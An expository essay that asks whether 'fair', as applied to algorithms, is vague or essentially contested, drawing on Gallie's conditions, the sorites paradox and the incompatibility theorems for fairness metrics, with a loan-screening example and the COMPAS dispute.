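# Vague or essentially contested? How the distinction applies to "fair" and "safe"

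## Vague, ambiguous and contested words

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A word is essentially contested if the people who use it disagree about what standard it sets, and go on disagreeing for reasons that each side can defend. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced this second idea in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) for words such as "art" and "democracy". Both ideas are relevant to "fair" when it is applied to algorithms, because computer scientists have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which conflict. If "fair" is only vague, a more precise definition can settle the borderline cases. If it is also contested, people may be using different standards, and a more precise definition will not resolve their disagreement.

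Suppose a lender uses a program to screen loan applications. The program estimates each applicant's risk of default (failure to repay) and flags those at high risk, and the lender turns them down. To check the program, the lender runs it on past loans, where the lender knows who repaid. Three disputes about this case follow.

In one dispute about fairness, a program wrongly flags 12% of the men and 10% of the women among borrowers who repaid. Everyone agrees that these rates should be equal and that nobody can make them exactly equal. They disagree about whether a gap of two percentage points is small enough to count as fair.

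Another dispute is between the lender's lawyer, who calls the program fair, and a statistician at the regulator, who says it isn't. The lawyer means that the program applies the same rules to every applicant, while the statistician means that its error rates are not equal across groups. Once they explain what they mean, each accepts the other's claim.

The last case concerns two ethnic groups. Of the people the program flags, 60% in each group defaulted. But among those who repaid, the program flags 10% of one group and 27% of the other. Both can be true if defaults are more common in the second group. Two analysts have read these figures and understand each other, but disagree about whether the program is fair. One considers it fair because its predictions are equally reliable for both groups. The other considers it unfair because good borrowers in the second group are far more likely to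 be wrongly refused a loan.

The analysts' disagreement resembles a well-known dispute in American criminal justice over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. According to Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk score was equally predictive for both groups.

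### Vagueness

The classic illustration of vagueness is a heap of sand. A million grains make a heap. Taking one grain from a heap surely leaves a heap, so 999,999 grains make a heap, and so do 999,998. After 999,999 such steps, a single grain makes a heap, which is absurd. The argument also works in reverse, from the premise that one grain is not a heap to the conclusion that a million are not. Philosophers usually credit this puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek of the 4th century BC, and call it the sorites paradox, after *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, traces the paradox to the assumption that one grain makes no difference, which looks plausible but would make the word useless. Rejecting the assumption is also awkward, because that seems to imply an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one. Some philosophers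 accept that there is such a number and that nobody can know it, while others change the logic.

Only some arguments about unclear words have this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three requirements: an ordering of cases along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. The gap between men and women meets all three. Possible gaps can be ordered from zero to fifty percentage points, a tenth of a point apart. A gap of zero is small enough, and an extra tenth of a point never seems to matter, so repeating that reasoning leads to the conclusion that a gap of fifty points is small enough.

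A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when we know the relevant facts. A stock example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, is a man who is 1.8 metres tall. Measuring him again will not settle whether he counts as tall. Specifying a comparison group will not help much either, because each group has its own borderline cases. Someone who is plainly tall in the street, for instance, may be borderline for a basketball player. The borderline region also has no sharp boundaries. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins.

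A precisification is an admissible way of making a vague word exact, such as setting "tall" at 180 cm or more. A cut-off of 179 cm or 182 cm would do as well, but 120 cm would not, because many adults above that height are clearly not tall. Nothing in the ordinary meaning of "tall" picks out 180 over 179, so it makes little sense to ask which is true. People judge a precisification by other things, such as how simple it is and how much existing usage it preserves. If the lender writes "no more than two percentage points" into its policy, it precisifies "small enough" by choosing a limit that the ordinary meaning leaves open.

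Two other conditions are often mistaken for vagueness. One is a lack of information. It may be hard to tell whether a boy is obese by looking at him, and easier once his mother has calculated his body mass index. Philosophers call this a relative borderline case because it is unclear only by a given method of inquiry. They contrast it with an absolute borderline case, which no method could settle and which is what "borderline case" always means here. The lender also lacks information. It does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its error rates for all applicants are partly guesswork. This uncertainty comes from missing evidence rather than from the word "fair", and lending to a sample of flagged applicants would reduce it.

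The other is generality, which means covering many kinds of thing, as "child" covers boys and girls. In everyday speech "vague" often means "too general", but a general word need not be vague. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a study of Gallie's idea and its reception, takes an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. "Living thing" is more general than "tree", yet it may be easier to apply, because we can be unsure whether a large bush is a tree but certain that it is alive. So making a principle more specific need not make it less vague. "Lending programs must be fair to men and women" is more specific than "algorithms must be fair", but the two-point gap is just as hard to judge under either.

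### Ambiguity

A word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Bank", for example, can mean a financial institution or the land at the edge of a river. Most words are both ambiguous and vague, which makes the two properties easy to confuse.

A speaker can clear up an ambiguity, but not vagueness, by indicating which meaning was intended. I may stipulate that "child" means anyone under eighteen, but I cannot make that its ordinary meaning by intending it. An ambiguous word can also change its meaning halfway through a sentence, as in David Lewis's example of Scrooge walking along the bank on his way to the bank. This is harder to do with a vague word. Saying "he is either tall or not tall" is a cheat if the standard for "tall" shifts between the two halves. Learning that something is a borderline case should also change what we believe in a way that learning of an ambiguity need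 not. If we learn that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", we have a very good reason to stop believing that it is seaworthy, whereas learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal gives us no reason to doubt that all bachelors are men.

Ambiguous words cause verbal disputes. A useful sign of one, according to Pennanen, following the philosopher David Chalmers, is that the disagreement disappears once the language is clarified, as it did for the lawyer and the statistician. Their kind of confusion is common. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) surveyed how lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists use the word and found that they attach it to different ideas, sometimes within a single discipline. Even within law, fairness can concern how procedures are applied or how resources or punishments are allocated. Mulligan and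 colleagues attribute the bitterness of the COMPAS debate partly to a failure to make clear how each side was assessing fairness. This is probably only part of the explanation, because both sides' definitions are now standard in surveys of the field, and people who know both still disagree about which one a risk score should meet.

### Contestedness, concepts and conceptions

Gallie began by contrasting the remark that a picture is painted in oils with the remark that it is a work of art. Someone who insists that the picture is tempera agrees about what "painted in oils" means but disagrees about the paint. People who dispute whether it is a work of art may agree about every visible feature of the canvas, because their disagreement is about what makes something a work of art. Gallie called a concept essentially contested when its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about what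 that use is. He also required, among other conditions, that the word express a valuation and that each party recognise the others' rival uses.

The usual explanation of how people with different standards can disagree, rather than just talk past each other, separates a concept from a conception. The parties share a concept, but each has its own conception, or account of what that concept requires. Gallie imagined teams who all want to play the same game best but hold different conceptions of how it should be played, some prizing speed and others direction or spin. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) applies a similar division to machine learning. Its basic concept of fairness is the equal treatment of people who are equal in the respects that matter, while the conception built on it depends on layers of value judgement.

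The two analysts fit this pattern. Both want the lender to treat equals equally. One thinks this requires a flag to mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, while the other thinks people who would repay should face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. Each conception has a fairness metric below it, a formula that compares how a predictor treats two or more groups. Jacobs and Wallach say conceptions and metrics must be kept separate. They regard a dispute over two formulas for the same conception as one about measurement, and they place the COMPAS dispute among those between conceptions, which they regard as disputes about values.

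Waldron compares a vague word to a circle with a clear centre and a fuzzy edge. In his comparison, a word is essentially contested when people disagree about how to draw the circle in the first place.

A sceptic will suspect that the analysts, like the lawyer and the statistician, simply mean different things by "fair". Gallie anticipated this suspicion, acknowledging that the teams might be deluded in thinking they are playing one game. One test is to ban the word "fair" and let everyone speak only of "the same rules", "equally reliable flags" and "equal error rates". The lawyer and the statistician would then have nothing left to argue about, but the analysts would, because the lender has one program and must decide whether to change it. This is good evidence that the analysts' dispute is more than verbal. It is weaker evidence that they share a concept, since the sceptic can reply that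 what remains is a dispute about what to do, and that "fair" was never more than a label for it.

A word can be both vague and contested, as "fair" probably is. If the lender sides with the analyst who wants equal error rates, it still has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, which is the question about men and women again. Setting the tolerance at two points, in turn, doesn't settle which rates should lie within it. Gallie called essentially contested concepts "persistently vague", but he meant that a proper use today is no sure guide to a proper use tomorrow. Pennanen accepts that vagueness and ambiguity both contribute to disputes over such concepts but doubts that either alone could sustain an endless one.

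### The argument in four steps

The case for calling "fair" contested as well as vague, when it is said of algorithms, runs as follows.

1. **The main fairness metrics are serious readings of "fair".** *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) describes several of them as intuitively plausible. Jacobs and Wallach are cooler: formulas that compare groups within a single system leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers have meant by fairness, including remedies for past injustice. If a metric captures only a fragment of a conception, a clash between metrics may reveal less about "fair" than it seems to.

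2. **The metrics conflict.** When the base rate (the share of a group that has the predicted outcome) differs between groups, an imperfect predictor cannot in general satisfy them all. Without this, a developer could meet every metric and nobody would have to choose.

3. **Choosing among them is a value choice.** This does not follow from the conflict alone. Driving on the left conflicts with driving on the right, and a country can pick either without taking a moral position. The argument needs a reason to think that fairness metrics are different.

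4. **Theories of vagueness do not make that choice or explain it.** They were built for heaps and tall men, and the claim is that they have no account of why one analyst's standard should prevail, or of why the two analysts disagree.

The obvious objection to the last claim is that each metric is one more precisification. "Equal error rates" and "equally reliable predictions" would then relate to "fair" roughly as 180 cm and 182 cm relate to "tall", and there would be no need to call "fair" contested. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, come close to this position. They start from the paradox of the heap, match three philosophical accounts of vagueness to three approaches in AI policy, and diagnose disputes about both safety and fairness as vagueness throughout. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because they use "vagueness" very broadly, for any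 lack of agreed categories for judging a system. They also deny that mathematics can settle these disputes and call for deliberation among the people affected, which someone who thinks "fair" is contested could accept. The substantive question is whether theories designed for the heap contribute anything to that conclusion.

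## What makes a concept essentially contested

The lawyer and the statistician stopped arguing about a word when they discovered that they used it for different purposes. Gallie noticed that people who argue about art, democracy or Christian doctrine usually carry on after such a discovery. Each party learns what the others mean and still maintains that its own use is the proper one. Gallie thought that respectable arguments and evidence keep some of these disputes going, although no argument can resolve them. He did not think these disputes came from a clash of interests or tastes, which is how we tend to explain them in practical life, or from some deep-seated intellectual tendency, which is how we tend to explain them in philosophy. His imaginary teams show how arguments could sustain a dispute without resolving it.

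### The championship

The teams' sport is something like skittles. Players bowl at a set of objects, and each team specialises in one aspect of the throw, such as its speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no points, seasons or judges, and being the champions simply means playing the game best. Each team has loyal supporters and tries to win over a floating group of others through the quality of its play and the noise its supporters make. Everyone acknowledges which team has the largest following at any moment, but the other teams' supporters still call their own side the true champions because they believe it is playing best. The teams therefore compete both for the title and for acceptance of their own view of what should earn it.

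Gallie saw no general principle for deciding between the speed team and the direction team. They have faced different difficulties and excelled at different things, and any way of scoring them would favour one style over another.

Argument still has a role. Gallie imagines a wavering supporter of one team who watches a rival team, suddenly appreciates its style as a way of playing the game, and changes sides. The same performance slightly shakes the first team's firmer supporters and makes the supporters of more distant teams take notice. So evidence can have force even for people it does not convert, and changing sides can be reasonable for someone who was already close to doing so. Gallie concedes that this does not explain why speed first appealed to some people and direction to others, which we need psychology and history to explain.

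### The seven conditions

Gallie drew seven conditions from the example:

1. The word is appraisive, which means that it credits something with being a valued achievement. To call a team the champions is to praise its play.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole. Good bowling combines speed, direction, spin and the rest.
3. People can describe its worth in rival ways by ranking its parts differently, and none of these rankings is absurd at the outset.
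4. The achievement is open. It can change considerably with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict or prescribe.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word and has some appreciation of the standards they apply.
6. The rival uses all derive from an original exemplar whose authority every party accepts.
7. It is plausible that competition between the rival uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

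The first four are necessary conditions, and the fifth completes the definition. Gallie suggests why each of the four is needed. Complexity and rival descriptions alone would give us something like a set of facts that we can classify in several ways, and it would be absurd to insist on one classification without evidence or a method that favoured it. Appraisal gives people a reason to prefer one description, because they want to persuade others about what is worth doing. Without openness, however, experience might eventually lead everybody to accept one ranking. If circumstances keep changing, tomorrow's match may reveal unsuspected virtues in any of the teams.

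Gallie uses the last two conditions to answer a sceptic who suspects that the teams are not rivals, since one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. He replies that they are rivals if they all learned the game from the same exemplar, which could be a single team or a tradition of teams. Each side imitated and adapted the exemplar's play but gave most weight to a different part of it. Competition gives them a reason to keep using the shared word, since the speed team might never have become so good if it had not been trying to win supporters from the direction team. But Gallie has strong reservations about this defence. The benefit is usually hard to establish, and the harm may be too great, for instance if the sport impoverished its followers or divided them into savagely opposed political camps.

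### "Persistently vague"

The phrase "persistently vague" comes from a footnote in which Gallie rewrites the fourth condition. He also rewrites the third there, saying that a contested concept is liable to be initially ambiguous. He uses "ambiguous" and "vague" in a special way, so these phrases need not erase the distinctions between contested, ambiguous and vague words.

The ambiguity arises because a speaker may have one description of the achievement in mind while the listeners have others. It is only initial, presumably because of the fifth condition. Once the parties appreciate one another's standards, they still disagree but no longer misunderstand each other.

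The persistent vagueness is the unpredictability already mentioned, and the championship shows where it comes from. Some grounds and light conditions suit fast bowling better than others. After a good day, the speed team's supporters may say it has shown what speed bowling really is, and after a bad day, what speed can do when everything is against it. Nobody can predict which change in its aims will strengthen the team's claim to be champions.

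Being unpredictable in use is different from having borderline cases. A man who is 1.8 metres tall is a borderline case of "tall" today and will probably be one tomorrow, so the word is vague but its use is fairly predictable. A word's use can also be hard to predict when no case is borderline. Suppose an analyst who wants equal error rates objects to a loan program because it wrongly flags too many good borrowers in one group. The lender then builds a second program, which flags people for free debt advice. Being flagged is now a benefit, and the analyst objects that the program misses too many people in one group who need help. Neither program has to be a borderline case of "fair" for the analyst to reach these verdicts, but a colleague could not have predicted from the first verdict which errors would matter in the second program.

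Pennanen traces this usage to Gallie's earlier work. In 1949 Gallie called verbs such as "believe" vague because we cannot tell whether they have one meaning or several. Pennanen also thinks Gallie may have meant what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, the possibility that puzzling new cases will arise for almost any word we try to define. Some of those cases will be borderline, so a word can easily be vague in both senses. But the footnote is poor evidence that Gallie regarded contested concepts as vague in the way "heap" is.

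### Checking "fair" against the conditions

Gallie's examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a particular religion, and he admitted that none fits the conditions perfectly. Social justice is the closest of these to fairness. Gallie found only two popular descriptions of it, one in which people receive what they merit and another in which everyone who cooperates is assured of a worthwhile life.

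"Fair" easily meets the first condition, because to call a lending program fair is to commend it. A developer may use the word to mean only that a program passes a certain test, but will then need another word to say whether passing is good.

Fairness is also complex. According to *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Cambridge University Press chapter, people want a fair decision to follow consistent and predictable rules, come with reasons and show no favouritism, and many also want it not to further disadvantage groups that are already badly off.

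The two analysts give the rival descriptions that the third condition requires, since one prioritizes equally reliable flags and the other equal error rates. Fairness fits this condition a little less closely than the championship does. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team has to give some weight to every part of the game. But someone could hold that fairness consists entirely in applying the same rules to everyone, and give error rates no weight. This person would disagree with the analysts about what the parts of fairness are, as well as how to rank them.

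Automation is a good example of openness. Consistency is a demanding standard for human officials, who may bend the rules for friends and relatives, but a computer program can meet it easily. Programs are also good at finding correlations that make almost any difference between applicants look relevant, so a lender can easily give a reason for its decisions. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* asks whether we should call all these decisions fair, and argues that we should also look at the disadvantages the program creates. A standard that seemed sufficient for one kind of decision-maker may be too weak for another, and people who had only human officials in mind could hardly have specified the change in advance.

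The fifth condition is only partly met. The two analysts understand each other's standards, but parties to public disputes often do not. Jacobs and Wallach warn against mistaking a clash of conceptions for a dispute about measurement, and people who make this mistake do not fully recognise what they are contesting. A clear explanation can correct it, so it is a weakness in particular debates more than in the concept.

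The case for calling "fair" essentially contested is weakest on the shared exemplar. It is hard to name a lending program or risk score that everyone accepts as a model of fairness and that people with rival conceptions all try to imitate. There are three possible substitutes, but none is very good.

One possible exemplar of fairness is the precept "treat like cases alike". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered it the constant part of justice and fairness, but said the standard for deciding which cases are alike varies. Both analysts could accept the precept. But Gallie's exemplars are performances, and people can study a performance and argue about whether its speed or direction made it great. The precept does not combine the parts of fairness in any particular way, so there is nothing comparable to interpret.

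Another condition is a tradition that the rival users of a concept all claim to continue. For democracy, Gallie accepted a long, loose tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and pointed out that many different movements claim the French Revolution as their inspiration. Campaigns against discrimination might be the equivalent tradition for fairness. An analyst who wants equal error rates could easily claim to be continuing them, but it is less clear why an analyst who wants equally reliable flags would have to.

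The last is an ideal, a program that makes no mistakes. It would satisfy both analysts, and we could see them as arguing about which imperfect program comes closer to it. This gives them something in common, but nobody learned what "fair" means by imitating a perfect program, and some critics would reject the ideal. If past injustice has left one group poorer and more likely to default, a program that predicts every default correctly will still refuse loans to that group more often.

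The poor fit matters because Gallie introduced the exemplar to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. Without an exemplar, his theory cannot show that the two analysts share a concept, so other evidence is needed, such as that their dispute continues when they stop using the word "fair". The poor fit does not rule out "fair", however. Gallie kept art, which has had many independent traditions, on his list even though he conceded that he could not apply the condition directly to it.

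Ehrenberg (2011), in *Law Is Not (Best Considered) an Essentially Contested Concept*, observes that later writers routinely discard one or more of Gallie's conditions and still use his term. Ehrenberg concludes that essential contestedness is a framework for understanding certain debates, and that we should apply it when it is useful. Failing most of the conditions is a good reason not to apply it, but even a concept that meets them all may be easier to understand without it. On this approach, the missing exemplar counts against calling "fair" essentially contested but doesn't settle the question.

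As for the seventh condition, competition between metrics has plausibly improved the discussion, if only by forcing people to say exactly what they mean by a fair program. But *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies able to choose a definition may pursue their economic interests while appearing to be fair. Gallie similarly wondered whether competition over the word "democracy" would mainly worsen conflicts that had other causes.

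### Contested and contestable

Several writers have already applied Gallie's term to fairness in computer systems. Mulligan and colleagues describe words like "fairness" as "in some instances essentially contested" because these words serve different purposes in law, politics, markets and system design, so what is fair in one may be far from fair in another. Taken alone, this is better evidence of ambiguity than of contestedness, because people who use a word for different purposes need not disagree. Jacobs and Wallach give a stronger reason. They call fairness essentially contested because it has several theoretical understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* cites the constant debate among scholars and policymakers, and the fact that people who agree about fairness in the abstract may still disagree about how to achieve it.

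A concept is contested if people actually dispute its proper use, and contestable if something about it gives them good reason to, whether or not they do. Gallie wrote mostly of "contested" concepts and expected the two to go together, but many later philosophers have found contestability the more interesting idea. According to Pennanen, the political philosopher John Gray held that a record of disputes cannot establish that a concept is contestable. Another political theorist, Terence Ball, accused believers in essential contestedness of wrongly inferring from past disagreements about power or freedom that people must go on disagreeing. Pennanen answers that neither Gallie nor his followers argued this way. Ball later accepted a compromise from Andrew Mason, that political concepts are essentially contestable but only contingently contested.

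Ehrenberg illustrates the difference with the word "building". People might argue about whether the CN Tower in Toronto is a building. But spelling out the criteria for being a building would probably end the argument, because few people care much which criteria they use.

A long list of papers about fairness metrics is therefore not enough to show that "fair" is essentially contested, since some of them might be like the argument about the tower. Showing this requires a reason for the disagreement to persist after everyone has made their criteria explicit. The conflict between the metrics, together with the values involved in choosing one, may provide such a reason. If it does, "fair" would remain contestable even in a country where every lender had used the same metric for thirty years without complaint. Ehrenberg would no longer call the concept essentially contested there, since he thinks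 the description lapses once users largely agree. Others, such as Peter Ingram, hold that a concept can remain contestable even when its users agree. This view seems better suited to fairness metrics, because the lenders' agreement does not remove the reasons for preferring a different metric.

### The objection from "painful"

Gallie suspected that any concept which is complex, variously describable and open is also appraisive. *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* (Väyrynen 2014) argues that this is wrong. If someone has a mild pain for a long time on one day and short bursts of intense pain on another, which day was more painful?

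The answer depends on how much weight we give to intensity and how much to duration. "Painful" is multidimensional, meaning that its application depends on several features that people can weight differently, so it meets Gallie's second and third conditions. It also meets the fourth, because nobody can predict what new circumstances might lead us to change the weights. People can know all the facts about the two days, including how intense each pain was and when it stopped, and still disagree.

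Yet "painful" is not an appraisive word, according to Väyrynen. Most of us think that pain is bad, but someone who denied this would be making a mistake about pain, not about the meaning of "painful". Väyrynen also gives the examples of "money" and "same species", neither of which expresses approval. Economists define money by its functions as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and something can serve one of these functions without serving the others. Biologists weigh several criteria when they decide whether two populations belong to one species.

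Disputes of this kind can be worth having. If a hospital is short of painkillers, it may matter a great deal whether a chronic ailment counts as more painful than one with brief but slightly sharper attacks. A doctor might argue for giving duration more weight because chronic pain does more damage to a patient's life. People can also settle such disputes by negotiation. The staff might agree, for example, that they aim to keep pain below a certain intensity, and let intensity decide. Väyrynen thinks that disputes about justice sometimes end this way, when people agree to put equality of opportunity ahead of equality of income for the purpose at hand. This view is more hopeful than Gallie's, in which the contest is endless, although an outsider may still have good grounds for objecting to what the parties agreed.

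If Väyrynen is right, "fair" may not be a special case. We can say that a distribution is fair with regard to equality of opportunity but not with regard to desert, just as we can say that a person is healthy except for high cholesterol. This would weaken any inference from "people can rank the parts of fairness differently" to "fairness is a matter of values", since people can rank the parts of painfulness differently too. The claim that one ranking is better than another needs separate support.

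Väyrynen says explicitly that this explanation does not reduce contestability to vagueness, so it would not follow that "fair" is merely vague. Multidimensional words may well be vague, but their vagueness is not important to the explanation. We could measure the intensity of each pain exactly, time it to the second, and still have to decide how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as one minute of agony. Väyrynen adds, citing Waldron, that contested words may allow disputes about central cases as well as borderline ones. A defender of the vagueness diagnosis could answer that an unsettled way of combining several features is itself a form of vagueness, so this part of the argument remains open.

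Pennanen accepts much of the objection, agreeing that complexity does not distinguish "democracy" from "painful" and that essential contestability does little to explain what makes a word evaluative. But Väyrynen concentrates on the first four of Gallie's conditions. Pennanen thinks Gallie needed the last three to pick out the concepts he was interested in, and that these mainly concern how people use a concept, not its structure. "Humiliating", for instance, becomes politically contested when people use it to attack a harsh social policy, not because of its meaning alone.

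Pennanen's account places contestability in how people use concepts. People use a concept in an essentially contested way when they use it to interpret and address an important human problem, try to persuade others to adopt their interpretation, and are prepared to treat at least some rival interpretations as reasonable. The same word can therefore be essentially contested in one practice and not in another. A lender's compliance team might use "fair" to mean that error rates differ by no more than two percentage points, in which case they could disagree only about the arithmetic. The word would be contested at a public hearing on whether lenders should have to meet that test.

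This account fits the disagreement between the two analysts well, and it does not require them to have learned the word from a common exemplar. But Pennanen's claim that this sort of contest is essential rests on a large thesis about the human condition, which would be hard to test. The account also seems to count "painful" as essentially contested after all. Hospital staff who argue year after year about which patients should get scarce painkillers are addressing an important human problem, trying to persuade one another, and perhaps treating one another's views as reasonable. If so, "painful" is essentially contested in that hospital, even though it is an ordinary descriptive word almost everywhere else.

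## Why the main fairness metrics cannot all be met

The two analysts could stop arguing if the lender found a program whose flags were equally reliable for both groups and whose error rates were also equal. When one group defaults more often than the other, such a program is almost always impossible. The obstacle is arithmetic, so it applies however the lender makes its predictions, including when a human loan officer makes them.

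### Four rates from one table

Someone checking a program against past loans can sort the borrowers in each group into four boxes.

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) |

"Positive" means only that the program predicted a default, so a positive result is bad news for the borrower. The counts give four rates:

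- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that defaulted: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who defaulted: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who repaid but were flagged: FP / (FP + TN).
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters the program missed: FN / (TP + FN).

The analyst who wants equally reliable flags compares the groups' PPVs, and the one who wants equal error rates compares their FPRs and FNRs. PPV depends on the number of false positives relative to the number of defaulters the program caught, while FPR is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who repaid. If defaults are rare in a group, there are few defaulters to catch and many people who repay, so the same program can do well on FPR and poorly on PPV.

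### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the four rates into a single equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

It follows from the definitions in a few steps. Take a group of N people.

1. The number who default is pN. The program catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. Among flagged people, a share PPV defaulted and a share 1 − PPV repaid. So FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
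3. The number who repay is (1 − p)N, so FPR = FP / [(1 − p)N].
4. Putting the first two results into the third, N cancels and the equation remains.

The factor p / (1 − p) is the odds of default. The odds are 1 in a group where half the borrowers default and 0.25 in a group where a fifth do. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the other two factors are equal, so their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as their odds.

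The analysts' figures can arise if 20% of one ethnic group and 40% of the other default, 60% of flagged people in each group default, and the program misses 40% of the defaulters in each. The equation then gives false positive rates of 10% for the first group and 27% for the second.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, two groups have 1,000 borrowers each. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second default. In both groups, the program flags 80% of those who default, and 80% of those it flags do default.

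| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 500 | 200 |
| Repaid | 500 | 800 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |

A good borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be refused a loan as a good borrower in the second. The lender could remove this difference by wrongly flagging more people in the second group. Raising that group's FPR to 20% would mean 160 false positives, and if the program still caught 160 defaulters, the group's PPV would fall from 80% to 50%. A stricter program would probably also catch a few of the remaining 40 defaulters, but even if it caught them all, the PPV would be only 56%.

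Better predictions for the first group would not solve the problem either. If the lender cut that group's false positives from 100 to 25 and still caught 400 defaulters, the false positive rates would match at 5%. But the first group's PPV would rise to 94%, so a flag would now be more reliable for that group than for the other.

The lender can equalise two of the three rates if it accepts a difference in the third. In the table, the PPVs and FNRs are equal but the FPRs differ. The PPVs and FPRs can be equal instead, for instance if the program flags only 125 people in the first group, 100 of whom default. It then misses 80% of the defaulters in that group and 20% in the other. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, advise practitioners to consider this kind of consequence before trying to satisfy two metrics together, because a combination can be mathematically possible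 and still be bad policy.

Another common metric, statistical parity, requires the program to flag the same share of each group. The program in the table flags 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. Even a perfect program would flag unequal shares. Garg and colleagues show that when two groups have equal error rates, the gap between the shares flagged equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). So if the base rates differ, a program can combine statistical parity with equal error rates only if it flags good borrowers as often as defaulters, which is no better than flagging people at random.

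Statistical parity is compatible with equal PPVs, but the program would then miss a larger share of defaulters in one group than in the other. For example, it could flag 200 people in each group, with 160 of the 200 defaulting in each case. It would then miss 68% of the defaulters in the first group and 20% in the second.

### The theorem for risk scores

Many programs produce a risk score, such as a 30% chance of default, and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that such scores might meet:

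- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% default, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who default have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

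The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who default. (Ten people with scores of 30% contribute three to the total, and on average three of them default.) Let x be the average score of people who repay and y the average score of people who default. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

(1 − p)x + py = p

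This simplifies to x + y = 1 for a base rate of 50% and to 4x + y = 1 for a base rate of 20%. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect, with a score of 0% for everyone who repays and 100% for everyone who defaults. With equal base rates, the two equations are the same and have many solutions.

When base rates are equal, a lender can meet the conditions by giving every applicant a score equal to the shared base rate, but those scores wouldn't help it decide who should get a loan. More informative scores may or may not meet the conditions.

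Even when scores are calibrated for two groups, flags based on them can also be more reliable for one group than the other. Garg and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 people, adapted here to default risk. The program flags 60 people in each group, all with scores of either 50% or 75%, and people default at the rate their score predicts. In the first group, 20 of the flagged people have the lower score and 40 the higher, so 40 of the 60 default. In the second group, 40 have the lower score and 20 the higher, so only 35 default. A given score means the same thing in both groups, but the flags have a PPV of 67% in the first and 58% in the second.

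### More exceptions for yes-or-no predictions

A program that only flags people in effect gives each person one of two scores, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to it. But the conflict among PPV, FPR and FNR has exceptions that the theorem does not.

A program that flags only the most blatant risks might catch 50 of the 500 defaulters in the first group and 20 of the 200 in the second, and never flag anyone who would repay. In both groups its PPV is 100%, its FPR is zero and its FNR is 90%, so all three rates are equal even though the base rates differ. In Chouldechova's equation, (1 − PPV) / PPV is now zero, so the odds of default no longer affect the FPR.

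The theorem excludes this case because calibration applies to both flagged and unflagged people, while equal PPVs concern only flagged people. Among unflagged borrowers, 47% of the first group and 18% of the second default, so being unflagged indicates a higher risk in the first group.

Descriptions of the binary result often omit this exception. Garg and colleagues, for example, name only perfect prediction as a case where unequal base rates cause no conflict, yet their equation for the base rate reduces to 0/0 for any program without false positives. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) reports more broadly that the conflict can disappear if some combination of prediction and outcome never occurs. This condition covers the cautious program, which has no false positives, and also an absurd program whose every flag is wrong, with a PPV of zero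 and an FNR of 100% in both groups.

Few lenders could use either program, but these exceptions make the claim "unequal base rates make the metrics incompatible" slightly too strong for yes-or-no predictions. The claim holds for any program that gets some flags right and others wrong.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. Angwin and colleagues' 2016 analysis for the news organisation ProPublica treated scores above 4 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be rated low risk. COMPAS therefore had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

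Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally predictive for both races, which is a claim about PPV. Other critics of ProPublica found that the scores were well calibrated.

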